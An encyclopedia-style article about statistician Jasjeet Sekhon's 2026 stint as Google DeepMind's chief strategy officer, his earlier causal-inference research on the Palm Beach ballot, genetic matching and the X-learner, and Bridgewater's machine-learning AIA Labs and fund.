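# Google DeepMind's hiring of Jasjeet Sekhon as chief strategy officer

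## The appointment and the organisations involved

Jasjeet Sekhon, a statistician, was chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, the AI unit of Google and its parent company Alphabet, for about eight months in 2026. He came from Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund firm, where he was chief scientist and head of AI. He left in November 2026 for Anthropic, a rival AI company. He held professorships at Harvard, the University of California, Berkeley, and Yale before and during his years in finance.

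Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind and at that time its chief executive, announced the appointment on LinkedIn on Wednesday 18 March 2026. Reuters reported it the same day in *Exclusive-Bridgewater's chief scientist Sekhon to join Google's DeepMind AI unit* (2026), and Amit Chowdhry reproduced much of Hassabis's text in *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis wrote that he and his co-founders had started the company in 2010 because they already believed that artificial general intelligence would be "the most transformative technology ever invented". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and building it is Google DeepMind's stated goal. Hassabis expected it to speed up science and medicine and raise productivity, but he called the challenges enormous and wrote that bringing the technology safely into the world would take thoughtfulness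 and foresight. He presented the hiring of Sekhon as part of the company's contribution to that effort. Sekhon would "partner with me on strategy cutting across research, commercialisation, policy and more".

Sekhon replied on LinkedIn the next day, and the trade publication CRN quoted much of his reply in *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. He called AGI a technology "without precedent" and promised to shepherd it responsibly. He wrote that he was joining Google DeepMind because he believed it was "the frontier lab best positioned to develop AGI safely to empower humans". A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Press reports of the appointment mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic more often than any other frontier labs besides Google DeepMind.

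### The post

A chief strategy officer usually works for the chief executive on questions that span departments, such as where to put money and people over the next several years, how competitors are likely to act, which partnerships to seek, and whether departments are carrying out the agreed plan. The officer rarely has authority over those departments. The job varies considerably between companies, and the officer's influence depends largely on how closely the chief executive works with them.

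Hassabis's phrase "partner with me" fits that pattern. The Indian magazine Business Today went further, writing that Sekhon would be "responsible for" the company's research efforts, commercialisation and policy. Soham Halder used almost the same words in *Google DeepMind Appoints Jasjeet Sekhon as Chief Strategy Officer*. Taken literally, this would put Sekhon in charge of DeepMind's researchers and products, which Hassabis did not write. DeepMind also had a chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He still held that title when Beatrice Nolan reported on the company's August 2026 reorganisation in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

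The closest thing to a published job description is a short biography that Bridgewater dated 15 June 2026, three months into the job. According to it, Sekhon "leads cross-cutting initiatives spanning technical research, commercialization, and policy". "Leads" is stronger than "partner", but it applies to initiatives that run across the departments, not the departments themselves. Bridgewater was also not disinterested, since Sekhon sat on its board. The safest reading of the two texts is that he worked on strategy with Hassabis and ran some projects of his own. Neither text indicates that research, sales or policy staff as a whole reported to him.

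It is unclear whether anyone held the title at DeepMind before Sekhon. In a post about the company's leadership, DeepMind (2019) named Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer; Shane Legg, the chief scientist; and Kavukcuoglu, then vice president of research. The passage on their duties mentions no strategy chief, but it was written more than six years before the appointment and was not a full list of executives. Reuters named no predecessor in March 2026 and did not describe the position as new. CRN called Sekhon DeepMind's "new chief strategy officer", which could mean either that the position was new or only that he was new to it.

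### Google DeepMind in March 2026

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The Royal Academy of Engineering's profile *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng* called the purchase Google's largest European acquisition. In a Davos interview reported by Fortune, Hassabis described DeepMind's original mission as solving intelligence and "then using it to solve everything else". By 2026 the unit did long-range research and supplied AI for Google's products. Its best-known work was Gemini, a family of language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks.

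In March 2026, Reuters and Business Today both described OpenAI and Anthropic as leading the AI market. Reuters wrote that Google had narrowed the gap, with releases over the past year that included an upgraded Gemini and an AI photo editor named Nano Banana. Alphabet's shares had nearly doubled over the same year. Business Today wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated because of their tools for businesses, and called the Gemini 3 models a strong counter from DeepMind. These are journalists' judgements of commercial position, not measurements of whose models were more capable or safer.

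Google took in $114 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 18 percent more than a year earlier, and CRN quoted Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as expecting capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Bridgewater had recently projected that the large technology companies would together invest about $650 billion in AI infrastructure that year. If both projections held, Alphabet would account for more than a quarter of the total.

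Google DeepMind was expanding its technical staff much more slowly than its rivals when Hassabis recruited Sekhon. According to figures from the research firm Zeki, published by Fortune (2026), its number of researchers and engineers had grown by about 27 percent a year, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic started from a much smaller base, as Fortune pointed out, so the percentages exaggerate the difference in the number of people hired.

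### Bridgewater Associates

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy clients. Its managers can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones and often trade with borrowed money. Ray Dalio founded Bridgewater in 1975. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater appoints veteran CIO as Board Chair following record 2025 performance* called it the world's largest hedge fund firm. Anirban Sen reported for Reuters in January 2026 that it managed about $92 billion at the end of September 2025 and employed 1,200 to 1,300 people. By October 2026 it managed about $102 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds*.

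Bridgewater specialises in macro investing, which means trading bonds, currencies, commodities and share indices based on views about whole economies. For example, a macro investor who expects a central bank to raise interest rates sooner than other traders expect might sell that country's government bonds, because bond prices fall when rates rise. Bridgewater says its mission is to develop a "fundamental, cause-and-effect understanding of how markets and ...", which is unusually close to the language of a statistician who studies causes. The firm turns that understanding into systematic rules for investing.

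Bridgewater's flagship fund, Pure Alpha, is named after the part of a return that comes from skill rather than general market movements. In the simplest formula, a fund's return equals its alpha plus beta times the market's return, where beta measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. If the market gains 10 percent in a year and a fund with a beta of 0.5 gains 8 percent, the market accounts for 5 points of that gain and alpha for the other 3. Luck can produce the same result in a single year, so investors want a long record before they attribute returns to skill. Sekhon wrote in his LinkedIn post that AIA Labs, the AI research and investment unit he had co-founded at Bridgewater, "generates alpha in global markets".

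Bridgewater's Pure Alpha fund returned 34 percent in 2025, and the firm made the highest profit in its history. When Nir Bar Dea became co-chief executive in 2022, Bridgewater managed about $150 billion and Pure Alpha had trailed its competitors for years, according to the Chinese financial journalist 杨 in *桥水改革初见成效，旗舰基金创历史佳绩，两大长期股东却折价离场*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. The fund had grown too large to profit from small and short-lived mispricings. Bar Dea, now sole chief executive, and Greg Jensen, one of three co-chief investment officers, deliberately shrank it, cut costs and put more money into AI. Jensen also leads AIA Labs, which he founded with Sekhon.

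Sekhon joined Bridgewater in 2018 as head of machine learning, according to the firm's *Jasjeet Sekhon*, and rose to chief scientist and head of AI. He built methods and led research, and Reuters reported that he held no investing responsibilities, so any description of the appointment as the hiring of a hedge fund manager needs qualification.

Sekhon kept a tie to Bridgewater after leaving. Hassabis wrote that Sekhon "now joins the board" there, and Reuters reported that he would take the seat after giving up his executive roles. Business Today wrote that he would "remain" on the board, which implies that he was already a director. Hassabis's wording is more reliable, because his post was Business Today's only stated source for the point. Earlier evidence weakly supports his wording. When Sen reported in January 2026 that Bob Prince would chair the eight-member board, the story did not mention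 Sekhon, but it also left out most of the other directors. An older list of seats by job title, in Bridgewater's *Our Operating Board of Directors*, includes two co-chief investment officers and a head of enterprise risk management but no chief scientist.

Bridgewater's board oversees the firm's long-term strategy, chooses and evaluates the chief executive, and approves budgets. As a member, Sekhon helped oversee a firm that invests based on forecasts of AI spending while he worked on strategy at one of the largest spenders. He had already written about Google from an investor's perspective in November 2025, when he and Jensen published a note for Bridgewater on what the release of Gemini 3 meant for economies and markets.

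### Reasons given for the choice

Hassabis's only explicit reason for choosing Sekhon was Sekhon's experience as chief scientist and head of AI at Bridgewater. He called him "uniquely experienced for this role", but did not mention his academic research or explain which parts of the Bridgewater work mattered to DeepMind. Sekhon said he accepted because he considered DeepMind the lab best placed to develop AGI safely.

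The remaining explanations came from journalists, and most concerned competition. CRN wrote that DeepMind was seeking "a leg up on the competition" and tied the hire to Google's pursuit of market share from OpenAI and Anthropic. Halder argued that leadership was becoming a critical differentiator in what he called the AI arms race. Chowdhry thought DeepMind was trying to align its technical advances with regulatory and commercial considerations, and that Sekhon's record of applying AI at scale inside a large hedge fund suited him to the task. Chowdhry's explanation is the closest to Hassabis's post, which named research, commercialisation and policy together. The competitive motive is plausible given Google's position that spring, but neither Hassabis nor Sekhon offered it, and CRN cited nobody at Google who did.

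### Chronology

- **2018:** Sekhon joins Bridgewater as head of machine learning.
- **2023:** Sekhon and Jensen found AIA Labs. By December Sekhon is its chief scientist.
- **26 November 2025:** Bridgewater publishes the note on Gemini 3 by Jensen and Sekhon.
- **18 March 2026:** Hassabis announces Sekhon's appointment as chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.
- **19 March 2026:** Sekhon gives his reasons for joining on LinkedIn.
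- **15 June 2026:** Bridgewater's biography lists Sekhon as DeepMind's strategy chief and as a Bridgewater director.
- **5 August 2026:** Hassabis gives up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu takes over daily operations.
- **16 November 2026:** Sekhon announces on the social network X that he has left for Anthropic, as the Chinese outlet 界面新闻 reported in *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官加入Anthropic* (2026).

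## Sekhon's academic career and research on cause and effect

Sekhon trained as a political scientist and spent most of his academic career on causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish what an action caused from what merely accompanied it. This research is the best-documented part of his working life because the papers describe the data, methods and failures in full.

### Academic posts

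Sekhon took an honours degree at the University of British Columbia in 1993 and a doctorate at Cornell in 1999, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023). His dissertation won a prize from Cornell's Department of Government. The same document, dated 18 December 2023, gives these posts:

| Period | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 to July 2005 | Harvard | Assistant professor of government, then associate professor from January 2004 |
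| July 2005 to June 2021 | University of California, Berkeley | Associate professor of political science, and of statistics from September 2011; full professor in both from July 2012; Robson Professor from July 2014 |
| From July 2020 | Yale | Eugene Meyer Professor, in statistics and data science and in political science |
| 2019 to 2023 | Bridgewater | Head of advanced data science and machine learning |
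| From 2023 | Bridgewater | Chief scientist and head of AI and machine learning |

Sekhon joined Bridgewater while he was a professor at Berkeley, before his Yale chair began in July 2020. Bridgewater says he arrived in 2018, while Sekhon lists the year as 2019. CRN wrote in March 2026 that he had spent the past eight years at Bridgewater, which fits the earlier date. A part-time start in 2018 might explain the difference, though neither Bridgewater nor Sekhon mentions one.

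CRN reported that he spent five years at Yale, so he probably left around the middle of 2025. He therefore also held a university chair for most of his time at Bridgewater.

His publications on subjects other than elections include studies of hip replacements and of treatment for severe influenza, and a 2023 paper in the economics journal *Econometrica* on data that follow many units over time. He has also written free statistical software since the early 2000s, and he founded the *Journal of Causal Inference* with Judea Pearl, Maya Petersen and Mark van der Laan. The American Statistical Association made him a fellow in 2021.

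### The basic problem of causal inference

A treatment effect is the difference an action makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. "Treatment" here can mean a drug, a training course, a letter or a badly designed ballot. Sekhon (2009), in *Opiates for the Matches*, explained the idea with a model that goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each person i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the effect on that person is

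τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

Nobody can observe both terms, because a person either took the training course or did not, and the other outcome never happened. More data of the same kind do not help, since every new person is also missing one of the two outcomes.

Researchers can compare groups instead, but the groups may differ for other reasons. Suppose that people who take a training course earn $12,000 the year after, while people who do not take it earn $15,000. Training appears to have cost its participants $3,000. But if the participants were poorer to begin with, and would have earned only $10,000 without the course, then the course raised their earnings by $2,000. The raw comparison mixes this effect with a gap of −$5,000 that existed anyway:

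observed difference = effect on participants + difference the groups would have shown without training

−$3,000 = $2,000 + (−$5,000)

Random assignment solves the problem for averages. If a coin toss decides who takes the course, the two groups will be alike in everything that came before it, including things nobody measured, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The last term is then zero on average, and the difference between the groups' mean outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

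Even an experiment can give misleading results if one person's treatment affects someone else. Sekhon described a trial in California in which teenage girls faced smaller welfare payments if they failed at school. Some girls in the comparison group believed the rule applied to them too, probably because they knew girls who were subject to it. The comparison group had in effect received part of the treatment, so the trial probably understated the rule's effect.

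Much of Sekhon's research concerned cases in which groups had not been assigned at random. He looked for situations that happened to resemble an experiment and developed methods to make unlike groups more comparable.

### The Palm Beach County ballot

On 7 November 2000, voters in Palm Beach County, Florida, voted for president on a punch-card ballot that listed the candidates in two columns, with a single line of holes between them. George W. Bush, the Republican, was first on the left and had the first hole. Al Gore, the Democrat, was second on the left but had the third hole. The second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the small Reform Party, who was first on the right. Someone who read only the left column could easily punch the second hole and believe they had voted for Gore. People called the design a butterfly ballot because its two columns of names resembled wings.

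Bush won Florida by a certified 537 votes out of nearly six million, and Florida decided the presidency. Thousands of Palm Beach voters complained about the ballot, and many said they had chosen Buchanan by mistake.

Sekhon, then an assistant professor at Harvard, was one of six political scientists who tried to count those mistakes. *The Butterfly Did It*, which he published with Wand, Shotts and three others in December 2001, lists their names in reverse alphabetical order, so his third place doesn't indicate his share of the work. All six had served as unpaid expert witnesses in one of the voters' lawsuits. The missing outcome, in the sense described above, was how the county would have voted on an ordinary ballot. They made a series of comparisons, each meant to rule out a different innocent explanation.

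Wand and colleagues began with other counties, building a model for each state that predicted Buchanan's vote in a county from its 1996 presidential results and the make-up of its population. They then measured how many standard deviations the actual count was from the prediction. Ordinary regression is unreliable here because one extreme county can pull the fitted line towards itself and make other extreme counties look normal, so they chose an estimator that gives no weight to a county more than four standard deviations from the prediction.

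Of the 3,053 American counties they could analyse, Palm Beach had the largest surplus of Buchanan votes. The model predicted 438 votes for Buchanan, and he received 3,411. Palm Beach ranked second in some versions of the model. In the main analysis, second place went to Jasper County in South Carolina, where a voting machine had malfunctioned. One precinct there recorded one vote each for Bush and Gore and 239 for Buchanan.

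The 1996 results do not support the idea that Palm Beach had many Reform Party supporters. The county did not use a butterfly ballot that year, and the party's candidate, Ross Perot, did slightly worse there than the same kind of model predicted.

The most persuasive comparison was with absentee voters, whose ballots had an ordinary design. If Buchanan had really been popular in the county, his support should have appeared on both kinds of ballot. He won 0.85 percent of the election-day votes but only 0.22 percent of the absentee votes. At the absentee rate, he would have received about 854 election-day votes. He actually received 3,310, which was 2,456 more.

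This was a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances, not researchers, had split people into groups. It was imperfect because voters choose whether to vote absentee, and those who do may hold different views. Wand and colleagues therefore made the same comparison in every other Florida county. The gap in Palm Beach was 6.3 standard deviations above zero, and the next largest in the state was 1.65. The usual differences between absentee and other voters did not produce such a large gap anywhere else in Florida.

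The remaining question was which candidate had lost the misplaced votes. Across the county's 515 precincts, Buchanan did better where Bill Nelson, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, did better, which is strange for a conservative. Other Reform candidates, whose races were not on the butterfly page, did worse in the Democratic precincts, as one would expect.

Records of individual ballots made the estimate sharper. Among people who voted for Nelson, 10.2 in every thousand chose Buchanan on the butterfly ballot, against 1.7 in every thousand on the absentee ballot. Nelson received 269,835 election-day votes in the county, so the number of mistaken Buchanan votes comes to

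(0.0102 − 0.0017) × 269,835 ≈ 2,300.

About 90 percent of Nelson's absentee voters also chose Gore. Wand and colleagues concluded that at least 2,000 of the 2,300 votes would have gone to Gore. That is nearly four times Bush's margin.

Officials had overwritten the ballot records for 25 precincts, and no other county offered similar records for comparison. The estimate from these records also assumes that Nelson's absentee and election-day voters liked Buchanan equally. But the three methods use different data and assumptions, and all put the misdirected votes between about 2,300 and 3,000. For the certified winner to have won without the misdirected votes, all three estimates would have to be too high by a factor of four or more.

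The figure of 2,000 also leaves out people who punched two holes and so cast no valid vote for president. According to The Nation's *On Butterfly Wings*, the Palm Beach Post found 5,330 ballots with holes for both Gore and Buchanan and another 2,908 with holes for Gore and the Socialist candidate, and estimated that Gore lost 6,600 votes this way. The study by Sekhon and his colleagues therefore gives a cautious estimate of the votes Gore lost to the ballot's design. Florida's Supreme Court dismissed the voters' lawsuits because it found the ballot lawful, without ruling on how the design had affected the vote.

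### Genetic matching

Most causal questions don't come with a ready comparison such as a second ballot, so researchers often use matching. They pair each treated person with an untreated person who looks similar, then compare the outcomes. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, described the aim as imitating a randomised experiment as closely as possible by choosing groups with similar characteristics.

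Similarity is hard to define when people differ in age, schooling, income and much else. By 2009 researchers mostly relied on two measures. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the differences between two people after adjusting for how widely each characteristic varies and how the characteristics vary together. The propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics would receive the treatment, and researchers pair people whose probabilities are close. Either method can leave the matched groups unlike each other, so careful researchers compare the groups, adjust the model and match again.

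Diamond and Sekhon (2012), in *Genetic Matching for Estimating Causal Effects*, reviewed a decade of articles in a leading economics journal and found 23 that applied matching to real data. Only 11 reported any measure of how alike the matched groups were, and only one reported it for every variable. Diamond and Sekhon proposed having a computer check and adjust the matches. An early version of the paper won a prize in political methodology in 2005, and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the final version in 2013.

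Their method adds a weight for each characteristic to the Mahalanobis distance. For two people with characteristics Xᵢ and Xⱼ, the distance is

d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, W) = √[ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)ᵀ (S^(−1/2))ᵀ W S^(−1/2) (Xᵢ − Xⱼ) ],

where S records how the characteristics vary together and W holds the weights. If the characteristics are unrelated to one another, this reduces to something much simpler. Divide each difference by that characteristic's standard deviation, square it, multiply it by its weight, add up the results and take the square root.

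An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Two people took a training course, four did not, and a researcher wants to match each participant with a non-participant by age and previous earnings.

| Person | Age | Earnings before | Earnings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 1 | 30 | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Trained 2 | 40 | $20,000 | $23,000 |
| Untrained A | 31 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
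| Untrained B | 39 | $10,500 | $11,500 |
| Untrained C | 41 | $24,000 | $25,000 |
| Untrained D | 31 | $20,500 | $21,500 |

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 years for age and $5,000 for earnings. With equal weights, the distance from Trained 1 to A is √(0.1² + 0.8²) = 0.81, and the distance to B is √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.91. The researcher picks A, and by the same arithmetic picks C for Trained 2. But A and C had earned $19,000 on average before the course, compared with $15,000 for the participants. Comparing earnings afterwards gives $18,000 − $20,000, as if the course had lowered earnings by $2,000.

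If the weight on earnings is raised to 4 and the weight on age stays at 1, the distance from Trained 1 to A rises to 1.60, while the distance to B is 0.92, so B becomes the match. D replaces C in the same way. The new comparison group has an average age of 35, the same as the participants, and average previous earnings of $15,500. The estimated effect is now $18,000 − $16,500 = $1,500. Everyone in the untrained group gained $1,000 without the course and each participant gained $3,000, so the true effect in this example is $2,000, which is much closer to the new estimate than to the first.

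Nobody could find good weights by hand for ten or twenty characteristics. Diamond and Sekhon used an evolutionary search, which gives the method its name. The program starts with a batch of, say, 1,000 sets of weights. It matches the whole sample under each set and scores the resulting groups on how alike they are. It then produces a new batch from the sets that scored well and repeats the process until the scores stop improving.

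The score reflects the worst remaining difference between the two matched groups. For each characteristic, the program tests whether the groups differ in their average and in the shape of their distribution. Each test yields a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The program searches for the weights that make the lowest p-value as high as possible. It doesn't use the outcome, so a researcher cannot use the search to get a desired effect.

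Diamond and Sekhon first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In one simulation, the true effect was $1,000 and every relevant characteristic was available. Genetic matching was off by 4 percent on average, while a plain comparison of the groups with no adjustment was off by 48.5 percent. Matching on a propensity score from a standard but wrongly specified model was off by 51 percent, which was worse than making no adjustment, and two machine-learning versions of the score did worse still.

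The harder test used a job-training programme from the 1970s that had chosen its participants at random, so the true effect was roughly known. Following an idea of the economist Robert LaLonde, Diamond and Sekhon discarded the experiment's comparison group and looked for substitutes in two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). They repeated this for three overlapping samples of participants that earlier researchers had defined. The figures in brackets are the lowest p-values after matching, and higher values mean the matched groups were more alike.

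| Sample of participants | Effect in the experiment | Matched to CPS | Matched to PSID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's | $1,794 | $1,734 (0.21) | $1,045 (0.029) |
| Smith and Todd's | $2,748 | $1,631 (0.46) | $1,331 (0.089) |
| LaLonde's | $886 | $281 (0.23) | −$571 (0.024) |

The first result is only $60 from the experimental figure, but some of that closeness must be luck, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −$298 to $3,766. For every sample, the survey that gave the better balance also gave the better estimate, which supports the method. But the estimate from the best-balanced groups, with a score of 0.46, was more than $1,100 from the experimental figure.

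Diamond and Sekhon pointed to gaps in the data. LaLonde's sample, which gave the worst results, has only one year of previous earnings. The programme had also recruited former addicts and former prisoners, but the variables available for matching did not record addiction or imprisonment, so no weighting of age, schooling and income could match people on them.

### The case against relying on matching

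Sekhon had already made this objection in *Opiates for the Matches*, a review of the field. He argued that matching relies on the same assumption as regression, the standard way to adjust for differences between groups. Both methods assume that treatment is as good as random once the researcher has accounted for the measured characteristics. Many social scientists at the time considered matching an improvement on regression. It does have one advantage, since it does not require the relationships between variables to follow straight lines, but the shared assumption matters far more, and the data cannot confirm it.

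They can sometimes expose it as false. Sekhon recommended placebo tests, in which a researcher applies a method to a case where the true effect must be zero. His example was a dispute about whether telephone calls persuade people to vote. Alan Gerber and Donald Green had assigned calls at random in New Haven in 1998 and found no effect. Kosuke Imai argued that the random assignment had failed, reanalysed their data with matching, and concluded that the calls raised turnout.

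One placebo test used people whom the callers were supposed to reach but never did. The calls could not have changed their votes, yet matching produced an effect of −5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.3). Another test used larger experiments in Michigan and Iowa to estimate the calls' effect on turnout at an *earlier* election. The true effect had to be zero, but matching indicated that the calls had raised turnout by 1.61 points (standard error 0.26), about six standard errors above zero.

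The Michigan and Iowa test is especially damaging because it used exact matching. The people in each pair had the same age, sex, household size and voting record, and lived where elections were equally competitive. Genetic matching could not have improved the balance, because the pairs were already identical on these measures. People who answer the telephone and listen to an appeal probably differ from others in ways that voter files do not record, such as being at home more or caring more about politics.

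Sekhon still saw value in his own method, genetic matching. He reported in the same review that it had reproduced the result of a randomised trial of a heart catheter where other analyses of patient records had failed. He also cited an early draft of the job-training study as evidence that the method reliably recovered the experimental answer, but the six estimates in the published version are less favourable. His broader conclusion holds up better. He argued that researchers should presume the shared assumption false unless they have compelling evidence for it, and that without a strong design "no amount of econometric or statistical modeling" will turn a correlation into a convincing cause. By a strong design he meant an experiment, or an accident as useful as Palm Beach County's absentee ballots.

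Macro investing, which Sekhon entered about a decade later, can rarely meet this standard, because nobody can assign interest rates to countries at random and there are few good natural experiments.

### The X-learner

An average effect can hide a great deal. A letter that raises turnout by eight points overall might raise it by fifteen points for some people and put others off. With large data sets, researchers began to ask how an effect varies from one kind of person to another. In symbols, they wanted

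τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ],

the average effect among people with characteristics x. This is as close as anyone can get to an individual's own effect, which remains unobservable.

In 2017, Künzel, Sekhon, Peter Bickel and Bin Yu, all at Berkeley, proposed the X-learner, a method for estimating how a treatment's effect varies from person to person. It is a "meta-learner", a recipe that breaks the problem into ordinary prediction tasks, each of which any machine-learning method can handle. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their paper, *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, in 2019.

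Two simpler methods already existed. The T-learner (T for "two") fits one model to predict outcomes for treated people and another for untreated people, then takes the difference between their predictions. The S-learner (S for "single") fits one model to everybody, with the treatment as an input like any other. The estimated effect on a person is the difference between that model's predictions with and without the treatment.

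The X-learner begins like the T-learner and then goes further:

1. Fit a model μ₀(x) that predicts outcomes from the untreated group, and a model μ₁(x) from the treated group.
2. Fill in each person's missing outcome with a prediction, which gives an imputed effect. For a treated person it is Dᵢ = Yᵢ − μ₀(Xᵢ), the actual outcome minus the predicted outcome without treatment. For an untreated person it is Dᵢ = μ₁(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ.
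3. Fit a model to the imputed effects of the treated people, τ₁(x), and another to those of the untreated people, τ₀(x).
4. Combine them: τ(x) = g(x) τ₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) τ₁(x), where g(x) is a weight between 0 and 1.

Each imputed effect is a crude estimate on its own. Suppose the untreated model predicts a 30 percent chance of voting for certain people. One who received a letter and voted has an imputed effect of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and one who received a letter but did not vote has an imputed effect of 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. If 38 out of 100 such recipients voted, their imputed effects average 0.08, which is a sensible estimate. The modelling in the third step does this averaging.

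Künzel and colleagues recommend using the propensity score for g(x). If one person in six received the letter, τ₀ gets a weight of about 0.17 and τ₁ about 0.83. If τ₀ is estimated at 0.05 and τ₁ at 0.08, the combined effect would be about 0.075.

These weights explain why the method works well when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose ten people are treated and thousands are not. The untreated group can support a detailed model that captures the jumps and bends in its outcomes, while ten people support little more than a straight line. The T-learner subtracts the detailed curve from the straight line, so every bend in the curve appears as a false bend in the effect, even if the true effect is the same for everyone. The X-learner compares each treated person's actual outcome with the detailed curve. The bends then largely cancel, and a simple model can describe what remains. The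 other estimate, τ₀, is less trustworthy because it depends on the model built from ten people, and it receives almost no weight.

Künzel and colleagues proved a version of this. Let n be the number of treated people and m the number of untreated people. The T-learner's expected squared error shrinks at a rate of m^(−a) + n^(−a), where a is smaller the more irregular the outcomes are. If the effect follows a straight line and some technical conditions hold, the X-learner's error shrinks at a rate of m^(−a) + n^(−1). For a single characteristic and fairly irregular outcomes, a is 2/3. With 1,000 treated people, the second term is then 0.01 for the T-learner and 0.001 for the X-learner, leaving out constants. The full gain requires an untreated group on the order of n^(3/2), or about 32,000 people in this case. Künzel and colleagues conjecture that the advantage extends to other simple kinds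 of effect.

They applied the method to a well-known experiment on voting. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, researchers sent 38,218 registered voters a letter listing whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past, and promising an updated list after the election. Another 191,243 voters received nothing. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.3.

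The X-learner's estimates of the effect varied with people's voting history and were largest on average among those who had voted in three of the previous five elections. This was also a big group, so a campaign with a limited supply of letters should start there. Among those who had voted only once, a few had clearly negative estimates, which suggests that the letter put them off. Some recipients of such letters have complained to election officials.

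With nearly 230,000 voters and only seven characteristics, all three methods gave similar answers, so this application does not by itself favour the X-learner. The estimates of the S-learner and the T-learner had a correlation of 0.99. When Künzel and colleagues drew smaller samples from simulated data modelled on the experiment, the X-learner had the smallest errors and the T-learner the largest. A second application also favoured the X-learner. In a study of whether doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people, with 501 respondents, the S-learner put almost everyone's effect near zero, although the experiment had found a clear average effect.

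Other methods can do better under conditions that the same paper describes:

- **The treatment does nothing for most people.** The S-learner usually wins, because its single model can leave the treatment out altogether. The same habit misled it in Miami.
- **The effect is complicated and the two groups' outcomes have nothing in common.** The T-learner does especially well, since information from one group is then no help with the other. The X-learner often kept up with it in simulations.

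Künzel and colleagues generally recommend the X-learner unless there is strong reason to think that the effect is mostly zero. A competing method, the R-learner, first estimates each person's probability of treatment and expected outcome, then finds the treatment effects that best explain the remaining variation in outcomes. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) says the R-learner estimates effects accurately even when those first estimates are less accurate.

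All of these methods also need the assumption that Sekhon had warned about in 2009. The Michigan researchers had assigned their letters at random, so unmeasured differences between the groups could arise only by chance. When people choose their own treatment, the X-learner can still be used to estimate in detail how an effect varies, but hidden differences between the groups could distort every estimate.

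## AIA Labs and its investment fund

Bridgewater hired Sekhon in 2018 to work on an "artificial investor" that could do everything a human investor does, an idea Greg Jensen had pursued since 2012. The project became AIA Labs in 2023. In July 2024 Bridgewater opened the AIA Macro Fund to clients. Machine learning makes the fund's investment decisions. The fund has gained in every period for which journalists have published a figure, but its record is too short to show whether the gains came from skill or luck.

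### From 2012 to the opening of the fund

Bridgewater already used computers to invest in 2012, but people wrote the rules. In what the firm calls an expert system, an investor works out how, for example, a rise in oil prices should affect the currencies of oil exporters, and a computer applies that rule to new data. Jensen wanted the computer to find the rules as well, and told Institutional Investor (2026) that the aim since 2012 had been computers that were "generating the insights themselves". In a note on press coverage of the fund, Bridgewater (2024) listed David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's question-answering system Watson, among the people it brought in, and gave his dates as 2012 to 2021.

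Jensen also backed the idea with his own money. He told Basak (2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*) that he had invested in OpenAI's first funding round and was later one of the first investors in Anthropic, which went on to employ Sekhon.

Jensen sought Sekhon out for his work on causal inference, according to *How 9 hedge funds including Bridgewater, Millennium and AQR are thinking about AI* (Chan, 2023). That work fitted the firm's cause-and-effect approach to investing. According to his profile on the firm's website, Sekhon specialised in estimating causal relationships from limited and noisy data. Market data are noisy because most price movements are unpredictable, and limited because events such as recessions are rare.

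Accounts of when the AI effort began differ because they count from different events. Reuters dates it from Sekhon's hiring in 2018. Sekhon wrote that he and Jensen founded AIA Labs in 2023, and Basak reported that Bridgewater formed the division early that year. Institutional Investor probably also dates the lab to 2023. It mentions 2022 and then 2023 before stating that the firm created the lab "that same year", which most likely refers to 2023, the year of the restructuring it has just described.

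AIA stands for Artificial Investment Associate, as both Chan and Basak reported. Bridgewater says the lab is trying to build an "artificial investor."

In late 2023 Bridgewater began testing the strategy with about $100 million from Pure Alpha. The AIA fund started trading for clients on 1 July 2024. Jensen argued that the work needed its own staff, because people responsible for Pure Alpha would treat it as a "side hobby". Machine learning is the main basis for the fund's decisions, but Jensen told Basak that people would still help manage risk, obtain data and carry out trades.

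### Who did what

Jensen runs the fund. Since 2024 he has also been responsible for what Bridgewater calls its Alpha Engine, which covers Pure Alpha and AIA. Sekhon was the lab's chief scientist.

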